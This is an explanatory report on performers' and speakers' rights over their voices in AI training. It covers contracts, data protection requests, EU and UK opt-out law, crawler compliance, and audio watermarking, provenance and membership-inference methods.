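In June 2026 more than 900 people in Britain signed an open letter against AI clauses in the contracts of child voice actors. Knapp (2026) reports in *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts* that the Agents of Young Performers Association wrote the letter after a major studio refused to remove such a clause for a long-running animated series. The association argued that a child's voice should not become "a permanent commercial asset" before the child is old enough to decide.

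A studio has an interest in such a clause because children's voices change, and a series that runs for fifteen years has to recast its young characters repeatedly. A replica could keep a character sounding six years old indefinitely. The child who supplied the voice would lose the later work, and so would the children who might have taken over the part.

Consent is especially weak for child performers because a parent normally signs and the child bears the consequences. English law generally binds a child to a contract for work only if the contract as a whole benefits them, so a young actor might be able to escape a perpetual clause, but only by taking the studio to court. A better clause would let the performer end the permission at 18. This would work for a replica the studio keeps as a separate voice, but not for a general model already trained on the recordings.

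The dispute also shows the limits of individual bargaining power. Families compete for a few well-known parts, and a studio that insists on the clause can hire another child. An agent can advise a family to refuse but can't make every other agent do the same. Only a collective agreement or a law could stop studios from making the clause a condition of getting the part.

### Old recordings and people without a union contract

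New terms usually apply to new work. The Pact deal would start in 2027, and its announced terms would not give actors a say over the sale of older programmes to AI developers. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 film contract does cover one use of older work. According to SAG-AFTRA, it requires consent and payment for replicas made "on set or obtained from other materials", so a studio would need the actor's consent to build a replica from a 1990s film. The contract gives the actor no clear right to refuse the use of the same film to train a general model.

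Game companies resisted even the rule on replicas. According to the union, in March 2025 they wanted the rule to exclude earlier game work and anything publicly available, including recordings on YouTube (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). These were bargaining positions, not final contract terms. The exclusions would have covered the recordings that developers can most easily get, and an actor with a thirty-year career has far more old recordings than new ones.

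Whether a performer gets union terms depends more on the production's contract than on the performer's membership. A union contract normally sets minimum terms for every performer it covers, including non-members. A member who records for a company with no union agreement, as Lehrman and Linnea Sage did through Fiverr, may have only the terms they negotiate themselves.

Equity's deal with Pact covers performers, not staff journalists. Journalists depend on their employment contracts and on any agreement between their employer and a journalists' union. Such an agreement may cover AI in the newsroom without mentioning voices. Freelance podcasters who own their programmes have no producer to bargain with, so the contracts that matter to them are with hosting services, networks and advertisers.

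Interviewees and callers have the least protection because they have no continuing job and no union to bargain for them. A collective agreement can make this imbalance worse, because a broadcaster that needs consent from actors but not from interviewees has a reason to license its talk programmes first.

### Why a contract doesn't bind a stranger

A contract gives rights against the people who agreed to it. Suppose an actor's contract forbids the producer from cloning the actor's voice, but a stranger clones it at home using ten seconds of dialogue recorded from the programme. The actor can't sue the stranger for breach of contract, because the stranger never agreed to it. The producer hasn't breached the contract either, unless it had agreed to prevent such copying and failed to take the required steps.

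The actor or the producer may have other claims over the copied recording, but not under the union's agreement. Similarly, a clause in NPR's contract with its presenters could stop NPR from licensing or cloning David Greene's voice, but it would not give him a contractual claim against Google.

In 2023, Stephen Fry told a festival audience in London that someone had used his readings of the *Harry Potter* books to make a synthetic narration of a documentary. He later signed an Equity letter, dated 30 November 2026, that asked the government for personality rights covering the public as well as performers. According to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026), the letter states that anyone can generate a replica and that there are "no protections in place". This overstates the gap, since data protection law and passing off can sometimes help.

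Only legislation could give everyone a claim against strangers. The UK government said in September 2026 that it would consult on digital replicas (Figueiredo, *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas*, 2026). In the United States, the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would let people sue over unauthorised replicas of their voice, advanced in June (CMS, *The War on Digital Replicas*, 2026). Such a right would apply to a stranger who cloned an actor's voice from a ten-second clip, but the actor would still have to identify them.

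### Equity's plan for mass data requests

Equity has also looked to data protection law for information that contracts don't provide. In autumn 2025 Fleming announced plans for tens of thousands of actors to send subject access requests, which require an organisation to tell people what personal data it holds about them. Digital Watch's *UK actors’ union demands rights as AI uses performers’ likenesses without consent* describes the aim as forcing technology companies and producers to disclose whether they had used performers' data in AI content.

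An organisation normally has one month to answer a request, or up to three if the request is complex, so a large number of requests adds to the pressure. If 20,000 people wrote to one company and each answer took two hours, the work would occupy more than 20 full-time staff for a year, so the company might prefer to negotiate with the union.

People who don't belong to a union also have the right of access. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a famous presenter and the most junior employee have the same right. Someone who once phoned a radio station has it too. For people not covered by any collective agreement, it may be the only formal way to ask what data a company holds about them.

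Getting a useful answer is harder. A producer can search its contracts and scans by name, but a developer may hold millions of clips with no names attached, like those in Emilia. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, has recorded technology trade bodies' argument that data in a model is not personal data if the developer can't tell whom it relates to. The law lets people supply extra information to help an organisation identify them, but for a voice that would probably mean sending a sample to the company they suspect of copying it.

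In 2024, a group of technology law researchers asked leading California businesses whether they had used the researchers' personal information to train AI. The group then complained to the state's privacy regulator, in a letter published by UCLA School of Law, that the replies were inadequate. Equity does not appear to have published results from a mass request. Its petition for personality rights, Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, says enforcement of existing copyright and data protection law is "completely lacking".

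## Opt-outs in EU and UK law, on YouTube and in podcast feeds

Under an opt-out rule, developers may use a recording unless the rights holder has objected in a recognised form. An opt-out is meant to apply to everyone, unlike a union agreement, which binds the employers who accept it. The EU adopted an opt-out rule for data mining in 2019. The UK government proposed one in 2024 but later stopped backing it. The rule is easiest to apply to a web page that stays on one site. It is harder to apply to a podcast episode because other companies link to the file, copy it and cut it up.

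### Articles 3 and 4 of the EU directive

*Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) contains the two exceptions for text and data mining that Swedish law implements. They apply to audio too, because the directive's preamble lists sounds alongside text, images and data.

Article 3, the research exception for institutions such as Sweden's national library, gives rights holders no way to object. The preamble also mentions the archives of public broadcasters.

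Article 4 covers everyone else and, as Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* notes, permits mining for any purpose, including a commercial one. The developer must have lawful access and may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. The exception does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner". For material that anyone can reach online, the directive's example is machine-readable means. For other material, a contract or a public declaration is acceptable under the preamble. A radio station could therefore announce that nobody may mine its live broadcasts, but would need a machine-readable reservation for the same programmes on its website.

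Whether training a generative model counts as mining is not yet settled. The European Commission thinks it does, according to CEPA, an American think tank. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU Court of Justice, took the same view in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about the Gemini chatbot. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) describes some of his views on such questions as provisional. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he also advised the judges to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. His opinion doesn't bind the court, which could decide the case without ruling on training.

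### What courts accept as an objection

The directive does not define "machine-readable", and national courts disagree about what it means. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* compares several rulings. In late 2024 an Amsterdam court held that no single format is required, but that automated systems must be able to detect and process the objection in practice. In October 2025 a Danish court accepted a scraping ban written in a policy on a public web page, which comes close to treating any text online as machine-readable. Neither case was about AI training.

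A third dispute concerned LAION, a German non-profit that collected 5.85 billion pairs of images and text from the web for a training dataset. They included a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke, which LAION had downloaded from a stock photo agency whose website prohibited automated downloading (Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*). In 2024 a Hamburg court thought this objection was probably valid. The appeal court disagreed in December 2025, because an objection in ordinary language did not count as machine-readable in 2021, when LAION used the picture (Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*). The case has gone to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Both Hamburg courts declined to decide whether the later training of a model was lawful (Nägele, Henn and colleagues, 2026, in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*).

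On that reasoning, a sentence in a podcaster's terms might fail as an objection to GigaSpeech, which came out in 2021, but succeed against a crawler today, because software has become much better at interpreting text. Szpunar's opinion takes a similar view. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, he accepts robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, and would also accept site terms if current crawlers can reliably interpret them.

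*Consent in Crisis* (2024), a Data Provenance Initiative study of the web text collection C4, found that robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of the text, while sites' terms of service restricted 45%. If only robots.txt counts in the EU, most of these restrictions would not be valid opt-outs there.

These cases did not raise the problem of spoken opt-outs. A host who refuses AI training aloud at the start of an episode has expressed an objection, and a speech recogniser could turn it into text, but a developer would learn of it only after downloading and transcribing the file.

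### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act also requires companies that supply general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to have a policy for complying with copyright law. The policy must include state-of-the-art methods for finding and respecting objections under Article 4. The companies must also publish a summary of the content used for training.

According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the summary should describe a company's public and private datasets, list the large public ones, name the company's crawlers and give the dates when they collected material. It should also list the top 10% of the domains the company scraped. For small and medium-sized companies, this is the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

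This would help a large broadcaster more than a podcaster. The BBC could look for its own domain. An independent podcaster's audio usually sits on a hosting company's servers alongside thousands of other shows, so finding the host's domain in a summary would not reveal whether a particular show was downloaded. The Commission recommends that companies answer rights holders' questions about specific domains, but this is voluntary.

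The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Rules on how long it has to impose a fine were still in draft in October (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). As of early December, it does not appear to have fined anyone for ignoring an objection. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

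Many speech models may be exempt from these duties. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission used a model that only transcribes speech as an example of one too narrow to be general-purpose. A model that only clones voices would probably be exempt for the same reason, while Gemini, which handles both text and speech, is covered. Makers of narrow models still have to respect opt-outs under Article 4, but they don't have to publish a summary of their training data that would help others check whether they do.

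A voluntary code of practice goes further than the Act. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to have their crawlers follow robots.txt and to respect other opt-out formats on a list that the Commission is drawing up with developers and rights holders. The Commission consulted on the candidates until January 2026 and plans to review the list at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. Meta refused to sign the code when it came out in 2025.

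### The UK: a proposed opt-out and no decision

British law has a much narrower exception, which covers text and data mining only for non-commercial research. A company that copies a podcast in Britain to train a commercial model therefore needs permission, even if the podcaster hasn't opted out.

The government proposed to change this in December 2024. It consulted on four options, which DLA Piper (2026) sets out:

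- leave the law as it is;
- require a licence in all circumstances;
- allow data mining with no right to object;
- allow data mining unless rights holders object, with rules on transparency.

The government preferred the last option, which resembles the EU's. The consultation drew more than 11,500 responses, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) reports that only 3% of respondents backed the opt-out. Most people who answer a copyright consultation have copyrights to protect, so the figure does not measure public opinion, but it made the proposal hard to defend.

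The dispute then held up a data bill in Parliament. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026) describes the compromise that ended it, under which ministers would publish an economic assessment of the options and a report on copyright and AI by 18 March 2026. In the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers dropped their preferred option without choosing another. The government now has no proposal for a training exception but hasn't ruled one out.

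British podcasters still have a reason to publish an objection. UK copyright law governs copying in the UK. If a company in Paris downloads a British podcast for training, it makes the copy in France, where Article 4 permits the copying unless the podcaster has objected.

### The tools and who they bind

The oldest tool, robots.txt, is a plain text file on a website that lists which parts crawlers may visit. A crawler that ignores it can still get the page. A site owner can refuse OpenAI's GPTBot by name but can't name a crawler they have never heard of, and an instruction to all crawlers also shuts out search engines. Google lets sites refuse training for Gemini under a separate name, Google-Extended, and remain in its search results. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a new common signal against training in robots.txt. Site owners could use it to refuse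 training without listing each crawler, which would solve much of the naming problem if other developers followed it.

Newer formats can carry more detail. With the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), owners can state in machine-readable form whether they have reserved mining rights and where to ask for a licence. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes it as one of several competing formats, some built for Article 4 and others with their own vocabularies. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which publishers and technology companies launched in 2025, lets owners set a price or require credit. It also works in an RSS feed, the file that podcast apps check for new episodes.

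Podcasters can use separate tags in their feeds to name a licence, ask other hosting companies not to import the show, and ask particular directories not to list it.

YouTube's setting for third-party training is off by default, so creators must opt in rather than opt out. Since December 2024, they have been able to let outside companies train on their videos, either all companies or ones chosen from a list. The setting does not affect Google's own use, which Google bases on the general licence that uploaders grant to YouTube.

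| Tool | What it can express | Who is bound | Weakness for audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which crawlers may visit which parts of a site | Signatories of the EU code by promise; in the EU, probably anyone relying on Article 4 | Applies to one web address, often not the one with the audio |
| Site terms | Any condition, including a ban on voice cloning | People who accept them; in some EU countries perhaps every crawler | Podcast apps don't show them |
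| TDMRep | Mining reserved or not, and where to get a licence | Anyone relying on Article 4, if a court accepts the format | Developers may not look for it |
| RSL | Permitted uses, payment and credit | Developers who agree to it; others as for TDMRep | Copies outside the feed may lose it |
| Podcast feed tags | A licence, and limits on importing or listing the show | Mainly apps and hosts that choose to support them | Standard licences rarely mention voices |
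| YouTube's third-party setting | Which outside companies may train | Companies that respect YouTube's rules | The uploader decides for everyone in the video |

None of the standard opt-out signals distinguishes speech recognition from voice cloning. A podcaster who is happy for episodes to be used to improve subtitles for deaf listeners, but not to clone the guests' voices, has to say so in ordinary sentences, the form of objection courts are least sure about.

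### How often crawlers comply

In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Taein Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied 130 self-identified bots that visited a university's websites over 40 days. The bots complied less often as the robots.txt instructions became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, reported that the share of AI bot visits ignoring robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to 12.9% by the end of March 2025. TollBit benefits when publishers worry about scraping. Its figures also include bots that fetch a page to answer a user's question, and some companies argue that robots.txt doesn't apply to those. The share for training crawlers alone could be quite different.

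Both sets of figures come from websites, not podcast hosts, and give little information about crawlers disguised as ordinary browsers. Disguised scrapers are even harder to detect in podcast traffic, because podcast apps fetch files automatically all day, and when a scraper imitates an app, its downloads look much like a listener's.

### One podcast in five places

Suppose a podcaster in Dublin interviews local musicians every week. The podcaster's website has a transcript of each episode and a robots.txt file that disallows all known AI crawlers. A hosting company stores the audio. The podcaster also uploads each episode to YouTube, a podcast directory lists the show, and a fan keeps copies of old episodes on a separate site.

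| Copy | Does the site's robots.txt apply there? | What else the podcaster can do |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript on the podcaster's site | Yes | Add the objection to the site's terms |
| Audio at the hosting company | No, unless the audio uses the site's own address | Ask the host to object, and put terms in the feed |
| YouTube upload | No | Leave third-party training off |
| Directory | No | Ask the directory to object or to remove the show |
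| Fan archive | No | Ask the fan or the fan's host to delete the copies |

The file therefore protects the transcript but may not cover any of the audio. Many directories only link to the host's audio, so an objection at the host would cover them too. Directories that keep their own copies need separate instructions.

The podcaster could argue that a clear objection on the official site covers the episode everywhere, including on the fan's site, because Article 4 refers to rights holders reserving the use of "works", not of particular copies. A developer would answer that a crawler on the fan's site had no way to detect the objection. The LAION case doesn't settle this, because the objection there was on the same site as the picture.

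Article 4 requires lawful access, which Szpunar reads as barring developers from using obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites. A fan's archive of free podcasts doesn't look obviously illegal, even if the fan never asked for permission.

The Commission is studying a registry that could close some of these gaps. Rights holders would register an objection together with a digital fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the content. A developer could then compare a file from the fan archive with the registry and find the podcaster's objection, wherever the file came from. This suits audio well, since music services already recognise songs from a few seconds of sound. But developers would have to check the registry before they reduced the episode to cleaned-up clips or acoustic tokens, which are harder to match.

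### Why speakers often cannot object

The right to object under Article 4 belongs to rights holders. *Measures to adapt exceptions and limitations to the digital and cross-border environment*, the part of the EU directive that contains the article, doesn't mention people who are merely heard in a recording. The Dublin podcaster owns the recording and can object. A musician who plays a song in the studio might also object as a performer, unless a contract has transferred the performer's rights to a record company. A musician who only answers questions usually has no such rights. A presenter on a radio station's staff has normally left these decisions to the station.

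Guests also can't use the technical opt-outs themselves, because they can't edit the robots.txt file, the feed or the YouTube account. If the podcaster turns on third-party training on YouTube, every guest's voice becomes available to the chosen companies, and the setting doesn't require the podcaster to ask guests first.

A guest in the EU or the UK can object under data protection law if a developer relies on a legitimate interest to use the recording. The developer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. But the guest has to write to each developer separately.

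### Why objections rarely reach finished models

A crawler reads robots.txt when it visits, so a rule added later does not affect files it has already downloaded. OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022 and announced GPTBot, with instructions for blocking it, in August 2023. Blocking GPTBot therefore could not have kept a podcast out of the original Whisper's training data.

Existing copies of an episode also remain after the podcaster objects. A developer who gets the episode from Emilia never visits the podcaster's site and so won't see an objection posted there. The AI Act requires a policy for respecting objections but does not expressly require retraining when an objection arrives after a model has been trained.

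A Munich court ruled that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies inside the finished model, and that the mining exception did not cover them because storing them no longer served any analysis (Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*). A podcaster could use that argument against a speech model that reproduced a passage from an episode, but not against one that had only learned how the presenter sounds.

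### Opt-out or prior permission

Developers' main argument for opt-outs is that a million hours of podcasts have a great many owners, and negotiating with each would take longer than building the model. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy paper that Meta funded, Biga (2026) argues that strict rules would leave countries without models that understand their own languages and culture. The Nordic libraries' experience gives this some support, since they needed broadcasts most where other speech was scarce. But they worked under a research exception or deposit rules, so their results support Article 3 more than they support letting companies train unless someone objects.

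Biga also argues that creators are still protected at the output stage, because copyright still applies to what a model generates. That is reasonable for a novelist whose paragraphs reappear in the output, but copyright did not help the actors who sued Lovo over clones of their voices.

The technology industry wants objections in a few standard formats. Wham (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, published by a policy project of the trade association CCIA, favours international standards and warns the European Commission against making developers support opt-out methods that don't work. Fewer formats would also help small podcasters, who can't reasonably be expected to maintain many. But a short list of accepted formats would invalidate objections that rights holders expressed clearly in some other form.

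Rights holders object to having to act at all, because an opt-out treats silence as permission. Many podcasters have never heard of robots.txt, and presenters who have died can't use it. In March 2026 the European Parliament called the existing rules insufficient and asked for fair payment. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave articles open to everyone have implicitly agreed to their use in chatbot answers. The law treats the same silence as agreement to training, and it is hard to see why it should.

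Opting out can also make a publisher's work harder to find. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, points to a passage in which Szpunar acknowledges that blocking Google's bots may affect how a site appears in search results. Google-Extended lets sites refuse training without this effect, but not every company offers such a choice. A podcaster trying to build an audience needs to be easy to find, and the surest way to keep a recording from developers is to put it behind a login, which most listeners won't use.

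Requiring prior permission would shift this burden to developers and let broadcasters sell licences, but it would do less for the people they record. The developer would ask and pay the Dublin podcaster. Unless the rule also required the speakers' agreement, the musicians could still learn about the sale only after it had happened, as under an opt-out.

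## AudioSeal and Content Credentials: marking audio and tracing its use

A podcaster who opts out of training, or a station that licenses its archive for one purpose, needs a way to find out what developers later did with the recordings. This involves three technical problems that people often treat as one. A watermark, an inaudible signal that software can recognise, can show that speech is synthetic, and a signed record attached to a file can show that a recording is authentic. To show that a developer used a recording in training, a broadcaster needs different marks or a statistical test of the model.

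Solving one of these problems rarely solves another. Suppose a fake interview with a podcaster appears online with a cloning service's watermark in it. The watermark is good evidence that the interview is synthetic, but it doesn't show that the service trained on the podcast.

### How AudioSeal marks synthetic speech

Researchers at Meta and two French institutes designed AudioSeal for synthetic speech. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, describe two neural networks that learn together. The generator takes a piece of speech and produces a faint signal to add to it. The detector estimates, for each of the 16,000 measurements in a second of audio, how likely it is that the signal is present. Training repeats these steps:

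1. The generator adds its signal to a one-second clip.
2. The software picks five short stretches of the clip. It restores some to the unmarked original, replaces others with silence or different speech, and leaves the rest alone.
3. It edits the clip in a way that an ordinary user might, such as adding an echo or compressing the file.
4. The detector estimates which parts still contain the signal, and the software adjusts both networks to reduce the detector's mistakes and the audible difference from the original.

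The generator therefore learns to hide the signal under louder sounds of similar pitch, where the detector can find it but listeners don't notice it. In a test, listeners rated the marked clips 77 out of 100 for quality and the originals 80.

The second step teaches the detector to find a mark within a longer clip. When the researchers marked one second of a ten-second recording, the stretch AudioSeal identified overlapped almost perfectly with the marked second (0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1). An earlier watermark, WavMark, scored 0.35. This precision is useful to broadcasters because replacing a single word can reverse the meaning of a genuine interview.

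AudioSeal distinguished marked from unmarked clips with at least 98% accuracy after 12 of 14 kinds of edit, but one kind reduced its accuracy to 61%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best detection threshold for each kind of edit, and a platform scanning unknown clips wouldn't know which edits people had made.

AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message that identifies which version of a model produced a clip. With 10,000 possible versions, it detected and correctly attributed 56% of clips, and it attributed 12% of the clips it detected to the wrong version.

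Anyone who has the AudioSeal detector can use it to defeat the watermark with little loss of sound quality, so San Roman and colleagues recommend keeping the detector secret. Outside researchers already use the published detector, so a company worried about deliberate removal would have to train its own version. A broadcaster with a suspicious clip would then depend on that company to check it for the watermark.

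### Newer watermarks and neural codecs

Neural codecs have since become the hardest test for watermarks because they rebuild speech from acoustic tokens, which can drop a faint signal that doesn't affect how the speech sounds. *NeuMark* (2026), which introduces a competing system, finds that AudioSeal is still highly competitive after ordinary edits but that neural codecs severely weaken it.

Several newer systems therefore put the mark into the compressed representation from which a decoder rebuilds the sound. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) describes one of them, DeltaMark. After processing by a neural codec that was not used in DeltaMark's training, its detector found 96.5% to 99.5% of marked clips, depending on the setting, compared with 55% to 91% for AudioSeal. With a second codec that was also absent from its training, DeltaMark found only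 7% and AudioSeal found none. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) also reports that training a watermark to survive one codec gives uneven protection against others.

A stronger mark can make speech sound worse. In *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a system to survive a particular codec. The training raised the system's recovery of message bits from 78.8% to 97.1%, but speech quality fell from 3.73 to 3.43 on a standard scale that ends at 4.5.

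LambdaMark, a watermarking system from the University of Toronto, has some of the best published results. In *LambdaMark*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) report an average detection accuracy of 99.9% across unedited audio and 11 kinds of edit, compared with 91% for AudioSeal. LambdaMark also kept an accuracy of at least 85% in every removal test, while each older system fell to roughly the level of guessing in at least one. However, LambdaMark rebuilds the whole recording from an altered description of its content, instead of adding a faint signal to the original. That may not matter to a cloning service, whose audio is synthetic anyway, but a broadcaster that marked its archive this way would be publishing reconstructions of its presenters' voices.

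These comparisons come mostly from people presenting their own systems, and the results depend heavily on test settings. San Roman and colleagues report 98% accuracy for AudioSeal after one neural codec, while Li and colleagues report 56.5% after the same codec, perhaps because Li's team used stronger compression. The newer systems probably survive codecs better, but no single percentage describes how well a watermark will work on the internet.

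### False alarms in a million clips

If watermarked audio is rare, even a very accurate detector can be wrong about half of the clips it flags. Suppose a platform scans one million clips, of which 1,000 contain a watermark, and the detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It will wrongly flag 999 of the 999,000 unmarked clips. If it also finds all 1,000 marked clips, about half of its 1,999 flags will be wrong.

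If *D* is the share of marked clips that the detector finds and *F* is its false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

1,000*D* / (1,000*D* + 999,000*F*)

The table assumes that the detector finds every marked clip.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 91% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99% |

If the detector found only 55% of the marked clips after compression, the share of correct flags at a 0.1% false-alarm rate would fall from a half to about a third. DeltaMark is better at detecting marked clips, but its false-alarm rate in the codec and compression tests was between 0.2% and 1%, which would mean about 2,000 to 10,000 false alarms in this example. AudioSeal had no false alarms in the same tests.

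Small experiments can't establish the very low false-alarm rates that a platform needs. LambdaMark's detector raised no false alarms on 100 unedited, unmarked clips, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would also raise none about one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.001%, a developer would need to test about 300,000 unmarked clips without a false alarm.

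A platform could reasonably use a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate to choose clips for a person to check, but removing every flagged clip automatically would take down hundreds of genuine recordings. An unflagged clip may still be synthetic, because many tools add no watermark or add one that this detector can't detect.

### Content Credentials for genuine recordings

A broadcaster can also label its authentic recordings. Content Credentials are signed records that follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The BBC founded this group in 2021 with Adobe, Microsoft and other technology companies. A station would sign an interview like this:

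1. Software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the audio.
2. It writes a record containing the hash, the publisher's name and the history of edits, including any use of AI.
3. It signs the record with the station's secret key and stores it in the file.
4. A listener's app recalculates the hash and checks the signature against the station's certificate.

If everything matches, the listener knows the station signed this exact file. The signature doesn't prove that the interview is truthful, or that the guest agreed to any use beyond the programme. A publisher can also sign synthetic audio, ideally labelling it as synthetic.

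The BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the New York Times and Microsoft worked on similar methods in an earlier partnership called Project Origin. In March 2024 BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, began adding Content Credentials to some of its pictures and videos. Content Credentials are harder to use for radio and podcasts. An FM broadcast carries the sound without the file's metadata. Many podcast hosting services insert different adverts for different listeners, which changes the file, so the service would have to sign each version.

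Online platforms often convert uploads to their own formats and discard the metadata. The audio still plays normally, but listeners lose the publisher's signature, the edit history and the means to check for changes. Copying the original metadata into the new file wouldn't let them check again, because conversion changes the hash. The platform would have to sign the new version and include the original metadata in its history.

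A publisher can include a statement about AI training in its Content Credentials. Unless the makers of a training dataset save that statement separately, they lose it when they convert the file and cut it into clips, as Emilia's makers did.

One remedy is to store the signed record in an online database and put a watermark in the audio that points to it. The watermark may survive a conversion that removes the metadata, but it can also cause deepfake detectors to mistake a genuine recording for a fake. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) describes two detectors whose training data differed only in whether the synthetic speech was watermarked. The detector trained on watermarked fakes learned to treat a watermark as a sign of fakery, so it missed fakes without one and misclassified genuine recordings after the researchers added one. A commercial detector also rated a genuine recording as more likely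 to be fake once it had a watermark. A station that watermarks its own programmes can therefore expect some detectors to flag genuine recordings as fake.

### The marking duty in Article 50

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act now requires companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that it is artificial. According to the law firm Cobalt, the mark can be a watermark or metadata. Metadata is easier to add, but a platform can strip it just as it strips Content Credentials.

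The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems placed on the market from that date, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act, extended the deadline for older systems to 2 December, which has now passed. Ropes & Gray says the European Parliament approved the package on 16 June and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The Commission published a code of practice on marking and labelling in June, according to the compliance website ComplianceHub (2026).

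Article 50 also applies to deployers, the people and organisations that use AI in their professional activity. They must disclose deepfakes of real people, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin. A radio station that broadcasts a realistic clone of a politician therefore has to tell listeners, but someone who makes a hoax at home for amusement is not a deployer.

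A regulator can fine a company for leaving the mark out of its tool's audio, but a detector that looks for the mark still won't find one in those clips. The AI Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't extend to Article 50, so a developer who releases a free voice-cloning system in the EU still has to comply. But people can keep using copies they downloaded before the deadline, or get tools from anonymous developers or companies outside the EU that ignore the rule. AudioSeal adds its mark after a model has produced the speech, so the model works equally well without it.

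The mark also gives no information about consent. If a presenter authorises one clone and a stranger makes another with the same service, both can carry the same watermark. The watermark identifies both as synthetic, but the presenter needs other evidence to show which was unauthorised.

### Marks that pass from training data into a model's output

To find out whether a model was trained on its recordings, a broadcaster would watermark them before publishing and later look for the watermark in the model's output. Researchers call a watermark "radioactive" if it survives training and can still be detected in that output.

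*Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (Epple, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AudioSeal can show that a model was trained on marked audio. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a music model on marked clips and another on the same clips without marks, then had both continue 200 pieces of music. AudioSeal's detector could not tell the two models' outputs apart. The researchers suspected that the model's codec had removed the mark before training. Marking each clip several times made the difference detectable but also made the mark easier to hear.

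Li and colleagues designed LambdaMark to survive training. They marked 2,500 speech recordings, fine-tuned three audio models on them and generated 100 samples from each. The detector separated these samples from those of unmarked models with 84.5% to 100% accuracy, depending on the model and fine-tuning method. It needed only the generated audio, not access to the model. For one speech synthesiser, 100 marked recordings were enough for 99.5% accuracy.

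A broadcaster could give each licensed developer a copy with a different mark. If one developer's mark later appeared in another company's voices, the broadcaster would know which copy had leaked.

These tests were much easier than the situation a broadcaster faces. Every recording used for fine-tuning had the mark, whereas one station's programmes might be a tiny fraction of the millions of hours used in pretraining. LambdaMark also worked less well with Spark-TTS, which, like many current synthesisers, uses discrete tokens. Even with a stronger mark, the detector recovered only 74% of the message bits, when guessing would give 50%. A broadcaster also can't add a mark to copies that developers already have.

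### Testing a model for a recording

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a recording was in a model's training set, and it doesn't require the recording to be marked. It relies on models often processing examples they were trained on slightly differently from new ones. Researchers usually summarise the results as an AUC, the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen training recording higher than a randomly chosen one from outside the training set. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

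Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the best results for speech synthesis in *Hearing the Whispers*. They fine-tuned F5-TTS and two other cloning models on thousands of recordings, leaving out some speakers. They then gave each model a recording as the reference clip and had it generate the same words. The models tended to reproduce a recording more closely if they had been trained on it.

This worked well for recognising speakers. With one of the models, three recordings per person were enough to find 85% of the speakers in the fine-tuning data at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and seven to nine recordings were enough to find about 95%. Identifying a particular recording was harder, with 28% found at the same false-alarm rate. It also required the testers to know which public model the developer had started from and to fine-tune their own copy for comparison. Long recordings with few pauses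 were the easiest to identify.

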